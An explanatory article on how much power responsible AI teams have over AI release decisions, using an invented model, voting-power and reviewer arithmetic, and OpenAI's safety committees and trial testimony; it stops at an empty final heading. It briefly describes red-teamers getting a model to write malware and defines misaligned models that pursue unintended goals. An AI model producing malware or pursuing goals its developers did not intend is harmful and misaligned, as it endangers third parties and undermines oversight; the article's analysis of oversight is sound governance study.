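# Responsible AI teams on corporate risk committees and in release decisions

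## What does it mean for a responsible AI team to have a say over release?

A responsible AI team is a group of employees whose job is to find and reduce the harms of their company's AI systems. Companies use various names for these teams, including ethics, safety, trust and preparedness. A release decision, or go/no-go decision, is the choice to release an AI system to users, release it with conditions, or hold it back. The team's say over that decision can vary widely between companies. Its objection may only appear in a report that the head of product might not read, or it may delay the launch until somebody has dealt with it.

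### What the teams do

Responsible AI is a young occupation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. Much of the earlier literature describes individual advocates who improvised, and developers who came across bias by chance or looked for it only after a public incident. Studies from 2023 onwards describe staff with job titles and routines, who test whether a system works worse for some groups of people than for others, design ways to explain its outputs, and record how it fails in use.

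At some companies, a responsible AI review is now a fixed step before launch. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. In mature programmes, product teams had to get through a responsible AI review much as they did privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 450 reviews of uses that the company classes as sensitive, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, between July 2025 and June 2026.

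An ethics team checks whether a product treats people unfairly, exposes their private data or harms its users. A frontier safety team checks whether a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also checks whether the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

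The research behind the two kinds of team has developed separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics researchers deal mostly with injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety researchers try to anticipate risks from capabilities. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields. Colleagues in one company may well engage with each other more than the papers do. Both teams can end up reviewing the same product. Microsoft, for example, reviews sensitive uses and also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) with thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

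Frontier safety staff can cite thresholds like these in an argument. Ethics staff often have less to cite, and many of those who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues said product leaders regarded their concerns as hypothetical.

### An invented model on its way to launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Larch. It plans to start selling Larch to the public as a general assistant in six weeks, and has announced the date.

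Testing comes first. The ethics staff ask Larch the same medical questions in twelve languages and find that its answers in Swahili are worse, and sometimes dangerous. The safety staff run a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers, and get Larch to write working malware within an afternoon. At this stage the team influences the release decision by choosing what to test and reporting what it finds. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

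Engineers then train Larch to refuse requests for malware and add a filter to catch what it fails to refuse. The testers' success rate falls from nine in ten attempts to one in fifty. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called the residual risk. It is seldom zero, so somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's judgement on that point before release. Microsoft says in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but someone at Microsoft still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

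Next the team writes a risk assessment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from older industries, suggests recording who owns each risk, how high the risk is before and after mitigation, and what the company plans to do about it. The team rates Larch's malware risk as moderate and the Swahili problem as unsolved, and recommends that Larch decline medical questions in Swahili for now. If the company asks only for the document, the team can give its views but can't stop the release. It gets its first chance to do so if the company also requires a signature from the head of responsible AI, who can refuse to sign.

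The committee meets a week before launch. It has seven members: the heads of product, engineering, sales, security, legal affairs, communications and responsible AI. They can approve the launch, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as a staged release that starts with a small group of users. This meeting is the only point in the release process where the responsible AI team could vote. If the team held a veto, it could also block the launch here on its own.

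The last stage is the launch. Some companies have a release gate here, meaning that a system can launch only after a named person or body approves it. If the responsible AI team is that body, it has one more chance to stop Larch. Once the model is public, the team can monitor how people use it and ask for changes, but it no longer has a say over the release.

By the time of the release meeting, the company has paid for the training and promised a date, so any objection puts both the money and the date at risk. Responsible AI staff interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) said that product teams often consulted them only after training, then rushed to fix problems before the deadline, if they could be fixed at all. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes doing most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is still time to build safeguards and less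 commercial pressure to skimp on them.

### The ladder of powers

Suppose the head of responsible AI objects to launching Larch, but the other six committee members want to go ahead. What happens next depends on what power the company has given the team.

| Power | What the team may do | What happens to Larch |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Nothing | It launches, and the committee never hears the objection |
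| Advisory role | Speak before the decision | It launches once the committee has listened |
| Sign-off | Withhold an approval that the release needs | It waits, unless someone senior overrides the team |
| Vote | Cast one vote on the committee | It launches by six votes to one |
| Power to delay | Postpone the release for a time, or until the company meets a condition | It launches later |
| Veto | Stop the release even if everyone else favours it | It does not launch |

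An override is a decision by a more senior person or body to release despite an objection. Overrides explain why the forms of say a team can have do not rank neatly from weak to strong. One vote in seven can give the team less influence than a sign-off, because six colleagues can outvote it without any of them being personally accountable, whereas overriding a refused sign-off requires a particular executive to take responsibility. But if the committee's rules require unanimity, one vote is a veto. The strength of a power to delay, such as the one held by a safety committee at OpenAI, also depends on its terms. A delay with no time limit may amount to a veto, while a three-day delay may have very little effect.

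Banking rules describe these powers more exactly. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) sets out several of them for banks in the European Union. Under the draft, a bank's head of risk management should be able to challenge management's decisions, and the bank should record the grounds for any objection. Decisions to which the head of risk has objected should go through a stricter approval process. A bank may also grant a veto over decisions taken below its top management body, provided that it specifies what the veto covers, how others can appeal and how the top body becomes involved. On the ladder above, a veto that business managers can appeal is a sign-off, and a company that advertises a veto may mean something like this.

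Every rung describes formal authority, the right to decide under a charter, policy or contract. A team's real authority, the influence it actually has, also depends on information, time and standing.

### Two kinds of risk committee, and three lines

The phrase "risk committee" can refer to two bodies. A board risk committee consists of company directors, who oversee risk and can hold executives to account. A management risk committee consists of executives and senior staff, who review risk and report to the chief executive. The committee that met about Larch is a management committee. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* assigns go/no-go decisions to senior management and oversight of those decisions to the board, on the grounds that executives without oversight can put short-term performance first.

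A seat on the management committee lets the team take part in the release decision, alongside colleagues who may control its budget. A board committee can overrule those colleagues, but its members have other jobs, meet a few times a year and would learn about Larch mostly from the people who want to launch it.

A committee's title is a poor guide to which kind it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rules of G42, an Emirati AI company, for its "Frontier AI Governance Board". The members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, which makes it a management committee in the terms used here. The evaluation separately scored whether a committee advises management on risk decisions, and gave G42 no marks.

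The usual rationale for having advisers who do not decide comes from the three lines model, which divides up a company's risk work. The first line builds and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the other two lines and reports to the board. At the invented company, Larch's engineers and product managers are the first line and the responsible AI team is in the second.

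Giving the responsible AI team a vote or a veto complicates this arrangement. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) explains in its guide *The Three Lines Model* that second-line staff who begin to set limits and policies become part of management. If the head of responsible AI votes to launch Larch, the launch is partly that person's decision, and the company needs somebody else to judge later whether it was sound. The EBA draft addresses this by keeping accountability with the business units and ultimately the top management body, however closely the risk staff were involved.

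Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed the model for AI companies and cited a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal auditors who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics described second-line staff who saw only what the first line chose to show them, and companies that divided responsibility for risk among so many people that nobody took charge of it. Both criticisms would apply to a responsible AI team that relies on Larch's own engineers for its test results.

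### Why companies consider such powers

The head of product at the invented company has a sales target that depends on Larch, but if someone uses Larch's malware to encrypt a small business's files, the owner may never have heard of Larch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a market failure: many of the potential harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to spend money on preventing them, and a company that delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

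Experts see a similar mismatch across the industry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study collected judgements and did not measure harm. Evidence from inside companies is more direct. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI work, and many report pushback from leadership when that work would cost money or delay a launch.

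A responsible AI team with no power over release may change nothing. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major product three months before it shipped, with the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened at a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. Such experiences lie behind the advice in SE-ML's *Establish Organizational Structures for Responsible AI Governance*, a practice guide for machine learning teams, to give an ethics committee real authority to delay or block a deployment.

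The opposite worry is that a team with such authority will block useful products. Its members can expect blame for a harmful launch and little credit for a good one, so they lose less from caution than the people who would have used the product do. Reviews can also delay launches simply because the team has too many to review. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, which draws on a panel of 12 experts, supports a central team with clear decision rights but cautions that a team answerable for every use of AI in a company will create bottlenecks.

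Not all practitioners want to make the final decision. Many of those Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as giving product managers good analysis. Among them was the scientist who had heard that the findings would not matter. This scientist was frustrated with product teams that compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful to people and affordable to run.

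## How much does a seat, a vote or a veto change a decision?

The head of responsible AI has one of the seven votes on whether to launch Larch. That vote changes the result only when the other six members are evenly split. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) surveys the ways researchers measure influence on committees. One of the two best-known measures, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, is the probability that a member's vote is decisive, meaning the proposal would pass if that member voted yes and fail if they voted no.

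### How often one vote decides

Larch needs four votes to launch, so the head's vote is decisive when exactly three of the other six members favour release. If each of them favours it with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of a three-three split is 20 × p³ × (1 − p)³, where 20 is the number of ways to choose three people from six. The Penrose-Banzhaf index sets p at 0.5, which gives 31%. But the company has announced a launch date, and most of the other members probably lean towards keeping it. If p is 0.8, the head's vote is decisive only 8% of the time.

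If the head also has a veto, a release still needs four votes, but the head's must be one of them. The head then decides the result whenever at least three others are in favour. If p is 0.8, that happens 98% of the time.

| Chance that each colleague favours release | One vote is decisive | One vote plus a veto is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

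A vote matters less, and a veto more, when the other members are keener to launch. Napel shows how to express a veto as extra votes. In the United Nations Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must agree and any of the five permanent members can block a decision. Ignoring abstentions, this is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and every other member one, and requiring 39 votes for a decision. By the same method, giving the head a veto on Larch's committee is equivalent to giving the head four of ten votes and requiring seven for a decision.

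A seat without a vote scores zero on this index, yet it can matter more than a vote. If p is 0.8, Larch has a 98% chance of launching when the head votes yes and a 90% chance when the head votes no. If the head shows the others how easily Larch writes malware, and this lowers p to 0.6, the chance of a launch falls to 54%, even if the head has no vote. Napel points out that the index describes the rules before anyone knows the issue. In an actual decision, alliances, friendships and skill in argument can matter more.

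The assumption that colleagues vote independently is also unrealistic. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) lists reasons why votes are correlated: members share information, have similar preferences, anticipate one another's votes or quietly agree beforehand. By Kaniovski's formula, with p at 0.5, a correlation of 0.2 between the votes of the other six cuts an independent member's chance of being decisive from 31% to 12.5%. Kaniovski's lecture slides, *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, use US Supreme Court votes as evidence against independence. Executives who report to the same chief executive are unlikely to be more independent than judges with life tenure. If all six follow the chief executive's lead, the head's vote is never decisive, but a veto would still be decisive whenever the six want to launch.

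The veto figures assume that the veto is final and that the head is willing to use it. If the chief executive overrides half of the head's refusals, the 98% falls to 49%. A head who fears losing their job may not refuse at all.

The calculation also allows only a yes or a no, whereas the committee can attach conditions. A head with a veto could agree to launch Larch provided that it declines medical questions in Swahili. The minutes would record seven votes in favour and no veto, even though the power to veto had changed what the company released.

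### Two reviewers instead of one

Someone with a decisive vote can still be wrong. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how organisations combine the judgements of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if everyone in a chain approves it, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough.

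A responsible AI team with a veto adds a second check that a model must pass. For example, two reviewers might work independently and each pass 90% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones. If both must approve, 81% of acceptable models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of unacceptable ones (0.3 × 0.3). If approval from either is enough, a model fails only when both reject it, so 99% of acceptable models and 51% of unacceptable ones pass. The table applies these rates to 100 models, of which 80 are acceptable.

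| Who must approve | Acceptable models released, of 80 | Unacceptable models released, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 6 |
| Both reviewers | 65 | 2 |
| Either reviewer | 79 | 10 |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both to approve keeps about four more unacceptable models from the public and holds back about seven more acceptable ones. This is worthwhile if releasing an unacceptable model does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as blocking an acceptable one. The ratio could easily be far higher for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but it may not be for a tool that summarises meetings. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) also accounts for the cost of each extra evaluation, which limits how many reviewers are worth having.

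Companies can create parallel checks by accident. If a product team that fails one review can take its model to a more lenient reviewer, the second review makes a bad release more likely.

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, ran the first large test of the theory, on more than 150,000 decisions by 609 mutual funds to buy stocks. Funds in which any one manager could buy a stock bought roughly 30% to 50% more stocks than funds whose managers had to agree. They missed fewer good investments and made more bad ones, as the theory predicts. But the effect was small compared with everything else that influences a fund's mistakes. Structure and the other variables together explained less than 3% of the variation in missed opportunities. Csaszar could also look up how the stocks a fund had passed over later performed, whereas a company that holds back a model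 can't find out what harm the model would have done.

The arithmetic overstates the benefit of a second reviewer if both tend to miss the same things. Suppose one in five unacceptable models has a flaw that neither reviewer knows how to test for, so both pass all of these. If each passes one in eight of the rest, each still passes 30% of unacceptable models overall, as before. But 21% now get past both reviewers, compared with 9% if the reviewers were independent. Adding eight more reviewers with the same blind spot would only lower the figure to 20%.

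Hospitals have tried a second check on a large scale. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, reports that these nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but that only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

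*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes one reason for this on children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. The nurses were short of time, and some thought the second check unnecessary for many of the medicines, which they knew well. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The paper calls the second check "performative at best". A responsible AI team that reads the product team's test summary and then signs is doing much the same as the second nurse. If anything, the team will be more tempted to start from somebody else's answer, because judging an AI model is harder than checking a dose.

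### When a delay pays for itself

Holding back Larch costs the company sales, and people who would have found it useful have to wait. A delay is worth these costs if:

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the delay

If a delay costs $200 million and the harm would cost $50 billion, the delay must lower the probability of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, because $200 million is 0.4% of $50 billion. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% would be enough. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the same delay would have to lower the probability by more than 20 percentage points. A power to delay therefore makes most sense for the largest harms, where even a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay.

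How far the probability falls depends on what the company does with the time. Suppose Larch has a 1% chance of causing the $50 billion harm, all of it from one hidden flaw. If a month of further testing has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and engineers could then fix it 90% of the time, the probability falls by 0.45 percentage points, which is just enough to justify the cost of the delay. The delay achieves nothing if the team can only repeat tests it has already run, and it achieves less if a rival is about to release a similar model with the same flaw.

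The rule helps to explain how reasonable colleagues could agree on every fact about Larch and still vote differently. Most of the harm would be to people outside the company. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, the head of product may count the harm as $5 billion and ask for a fall of 4 percentage points before accepting a delay. The head of responsible AI, who counts all $50 billion, would ask for a fall of only 0.4 percentage points.

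The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to support a decision than for settling arguments about frontier models, because nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point. For example, a person who wants to launch Larch on the announced date has to think either that the harm would be much smaller than $50 billion or that a month of testing would hardly reduce its probability.

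### Formal authority without information

So far, the head of responsible AI has known enough about Larch to form a view. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out what happens when the person with the right to decide knows less than the people making the proposal.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very bad for the boss, so choosing at random is a poor idea. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, though each dislikes the extra effort. The two may prefer different projects, but their interests overlap enough for the boss to gain, on average, from the subordinate's favourite.

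An informed boss picks the project they like best, but an uninformed one does better to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation than to guess. If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate therefore chooses the project with probability (1 − E) × e, despite having no formal authority.

If we apply this to Larch's company, the boss is the head of responsible AI, who holds the veto, and the subordinate is the product team. Suppose the head has time to investigate only one release in five, and the product team understands its own model nine times in ten. The head then makes 20% of the decisions, and the product team effectively makes 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough, so nothing goes ahead.

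Time pressure makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who can delay a project to investigate it. The boss should keep investigating as long as the chance of learning something soon, multiplied by the value of being able to overrule the subordinate, exceeds the loss from further delay. If a newer product will soon replace the one under review, waiting uses up much of the current product's useful life, so the boss investigates only briefly before approving it. A responsible AI team that gets a model a week before its announced launch is in the same position, even if the team's charter gives it a veto.

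But a boss who knows little can still use formal authority to get information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one plausible project would cause a loss and the subordinate can prove which one it is. The boss can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. Similarly, the head of responsible AI could refuse to sign until Larch's engineers hand over their malware tests and let the team rerun them. This works only with evidence the team can check for itself, not with an engineer's assurance that Larch "seems fine."

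In the model, a powerful reviewer can also end up with less information. The subordinate gathers information to get a favourite project approved, which happens only when the boss hasn't learned enough to overrule it. If the project is worth b to the subordinate, and E is the probability that the boss learns enough to overrule it, the expected reward for becoming informed is (1 − E) × b. A boss who investigates half of all proposals, and insists on the boss's own favourite each time, halves that reward compared with a boss who never investigates, so the subordinate finds out less.

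Subordinates may also withhold what they already know. When their goals differ enough from the boss's, telling the boss more only makes it easier for the boss to overrule them. At Larch's company, an engineer who expects the responsible AI team to block the launch might avoid running a test that could go badly. When goals are close, subordinates may instead share more with a boss who has the final say. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can reduce these problems by building a reputation for overruling people only on important matters.

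Likewise, if executives keep overriding the responsible AI team, its members have less reason to spend weeks looking for problems.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested a version of the model by having people play the two roles for money. Depending on the version of the game, 30% to 50% of subordinates made no effort to become informed, even though a little effort cost so little that it was almost always profitable. Lacking the final say seems to have discouraged them more than the theory predicts.

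Even when bosses in the experiment could expect to earn more by handing over the decision, they did so only about 40% of the time. Those who handed it over and then saw the other player overrule them were less likely to hand it over again in the next round. This is some reason to doubt that executives who give a team a veto will leave it in place after the team first uses it. Still, the players were strangers dividing up money, and engineers who care about the people using their product may keep looking for problems after losing an argument. The model's main predictions about who would try harder, and when, held up.

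The basic model also leaves out the financial incentives of real product teams, since its subordinates do not respond to money. Aghion and Tirole add a bonus for the result the boss wants, and find that a large enough bonus leads the subordinate to recommend the boss's favourite project every time. At Larch's company, the head of product has a sales target that rewards a launch whether or not the responsible AI team would have approved of it.

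### Why a count of vetoes misleads

Counting how often a team uses its veto can understate the veto's effect, because a product team that expects a refusal may fix the problem first or never propose the release. Aghion and Tirole raise this problem in measuring real authority. They note that anyone who counts how often bosses overrule their subordinates has to correct for the projects that subordinates never put forward.

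The effect of a veto can depend on how likely the responsible AI team is to find a flaw. Suppose Larch's product team knows about a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix. If the responsible AI team finds it at the release meeting, it will veto the release, and the delay will cost the company $200 million. With a 70% chance of that happening, leaving the flaw in means an expected loss of $140 million, so the product team fixes it and the responsible AI team has nothing to veto. With a 2% chance, the expected loss is $4 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so the product team leaves the flaw in and the model launches with it 98% of the time.

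An outsider counting only vetoes would see almost none in either case, although the veto prevents the harm in one and hardly ever does in the other. A long list of vetoes wouldn't prove that a team was effective either. Even a good reviewer will sometimes have to stop a release, because product teams don't know about every flaw in their models, but frequent vetoes could also mean that nobody had told those teams what standard they had to meet.

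Counting how often the committee's decision matched the team's view is just as risky a way to measure the team's influence. Under the assumptions of the Penrose-Banzhaf index, Napel shows that a member's probability of being on the winning side is one half plus half the index. The head of responsible AI, whose vote is decisive 31% of the time, would therefore be on the winning side 66% of the time. A member with no influence would still be on the winning side half the time, and more often if everyone tended to vote yes.

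Better evidence would come from comparing the model a product team first submitted with the one the company released, and from asking what the product team changed or dropped because it expected an objection. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, looking at who benefits from the decisions, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. If product managers bring their plans to the responsible AI team months before a launch, the responsible AI team probably has some real authority, even if it has never stopped a release.

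## What has happened at OpenAI, where a safety committee can delay releases?

OpenAI is the best-documented case of an AI developer whose safety reviewers have formal power over releases. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the company's charitable mission. When *Musk v. Altman* came to trial in spring 2026, current and former leaders and staff had to describe under oath how the company had reviewed its models.

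### A test in India and a disputed exemption

At the time of GPT-4, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board to evaluate new models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, told a jury that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, 2026). Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent for more powerful ones and wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably".

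The board had formal authority, but Microsoft had access to the model and tested it in its search engine without the board's approval. The test was one of the warning signs that led the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, before they reinstated him.

Another dispute concerns whether a model needed the board's review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model. She testified that this was false, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About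 Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, as the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. But according to Tokenfeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*, a brief summary of Murati's testimony, she sent the model to the board anyway. If that is right, the safeguard worked because one executive checked what another had told her. In either version, someone had to decide whether the model needed a review before one could begin. If the person who wants the release can decide that alone, the reviewers have very little power over releases.

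OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a top competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The TechCrunch report notes that OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission and who had profited from its change of course, so the verdict did not settle whether Murati's account was correct.

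The nonprofit's directors had more formal power than the Deployment Safety Board, since they could fire the chief executive. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the arrangement relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. She said the directors had come to doubt that they could trust what Altman told them. When they fired him, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly phoned employees to say there had been a coup. McCauley resigned after Altman's return. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Altman's view that the board could legally fire him but that in practice it hadn't quite worked.

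The directors therefore had formal authority but not real authority, because they did not trust their information and could not make their decision last.

### Who decides now

OpenAI's current process is based on its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework that it first published in 2023 and last updated in April 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical research, cyber operations and AI research, and the highest threshold is "Critical". A release goes through four stages.

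| Stage | Who is responsible | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety and preparedness teams | Choose tests and report the results |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Advise on whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Release the model, hold it back or attach conditions |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee | Require more safeguards, or delay or halt the release |

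The Safety Advisory Group, which works inside the company, considers how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation to the leadership, headed by Altman, who can reject it. The Safety and Security Committee is a board risk committee made up of directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can delay releases, which is an unusually strong power for a board risk committee.

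If Larch were an OpenAI model, the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether a one-in-fifty success rate for malware attempts was acceptable. Altman or another leader would decide whether to launch, and the Safety and Security Committee could still stop the launch. The head of responsible AI would have no veto and, like the rest of the safety staff, would have to persuade either the executives or the directors. The directors would first have to learn that there was a disagreement.

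It is unclear whether the committee must sign off on every major release or only has the right to intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, understands that the committee has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. But OpenAI had not published the contract when the campaign reviewed the arrangements in September 2026.

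### What the attorneys general added

The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its founding documents. The nonprofit kept 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, secured 20 commitments in return for not objecting.

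Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with OpenAI's original proposal of December 2024, which gave the nonprofit no role in AI safety. Under the restructuring agreements, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

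This last provision matters because thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to define and measure, so a committee limited to them could not act on a new kind of harm. But OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue. Larch's ability to write malware would surely qualify, but its dangerous medical advice in Swahili might not, in which case the ethics staff would have no committee to appeal to.

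The agreements also require the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Larch's head of product counted only a tenth of the $50 billion harm, but a director under this duty should count all of it. The director should also disregard the sales lost to a delay, though they could still weigh the benefits that users would miss.

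To keep the committee somewhat independent of the business, the agreements require its chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may observe the company's board meetings. The attorneys general can enforce these terms, and in principle they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly.

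Not For Private Gain considered the committee's approval rights the most important improvement on the original proposal, but identified factors that could weaken them. The nonprofit receives extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make the nonprofit's directors less willing to slow the company down. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. The agreements also tie the committee's powers to its practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI apparently set out in a non-public document in September 2024.

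### A second framework that names no decision-maker

In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from the Microsoft policy with the same title. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

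The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce it enough. If the residual risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" and OpenAI may deploy it. The framework does not identify who gives that approval. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group inform the written justification for accepting a risk. The framework mentions the Safety and Security Committee only as a body that sees material changes to the framework, and does not mention its power to halt a release. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

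Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and the commitment to stop further development of a model at the Critical level. OpenAI works with outside testers under the Preparedness Framework, but "may" seek their input under the new document. The new document also mostly excludes models that OpenAI uses internally, which the Preparedness Framework covers. These omissions matter because California can fine a developer for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the state's law.

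OpenAI says in the document that the two frameworks together describe its practices. The newer one explains how it meets baseline legal requirements, and the older one still applies where the company chooses to go further. This fairly answers the charge that OpenAI has dropped its earlier commitments, but it leaves the rules on who recommends and who decides mainly in a voluntary policy that OpenAI can rewrite. The committee's power to halt a release is better protected, because OpenAI cannot change its agreements with the attorneys general on its own.

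### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a release. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

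Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than a charter because he gave it under oath and it describes what the committee did. The delays caused by questions may be the more informative part, because the committee was using its formal authority to get information, and a count of its formal requests would miss them.

The testimony is hard to weigh because there is no public record of the dates of Kolter's two requests, the models involved, the reasons, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. Each delay could have been anything from three days for a missing chart to two months for new safeguards. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything burdensome. The testimony also comes from the committee's own leader.

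### Slowing Astra, then releasing it

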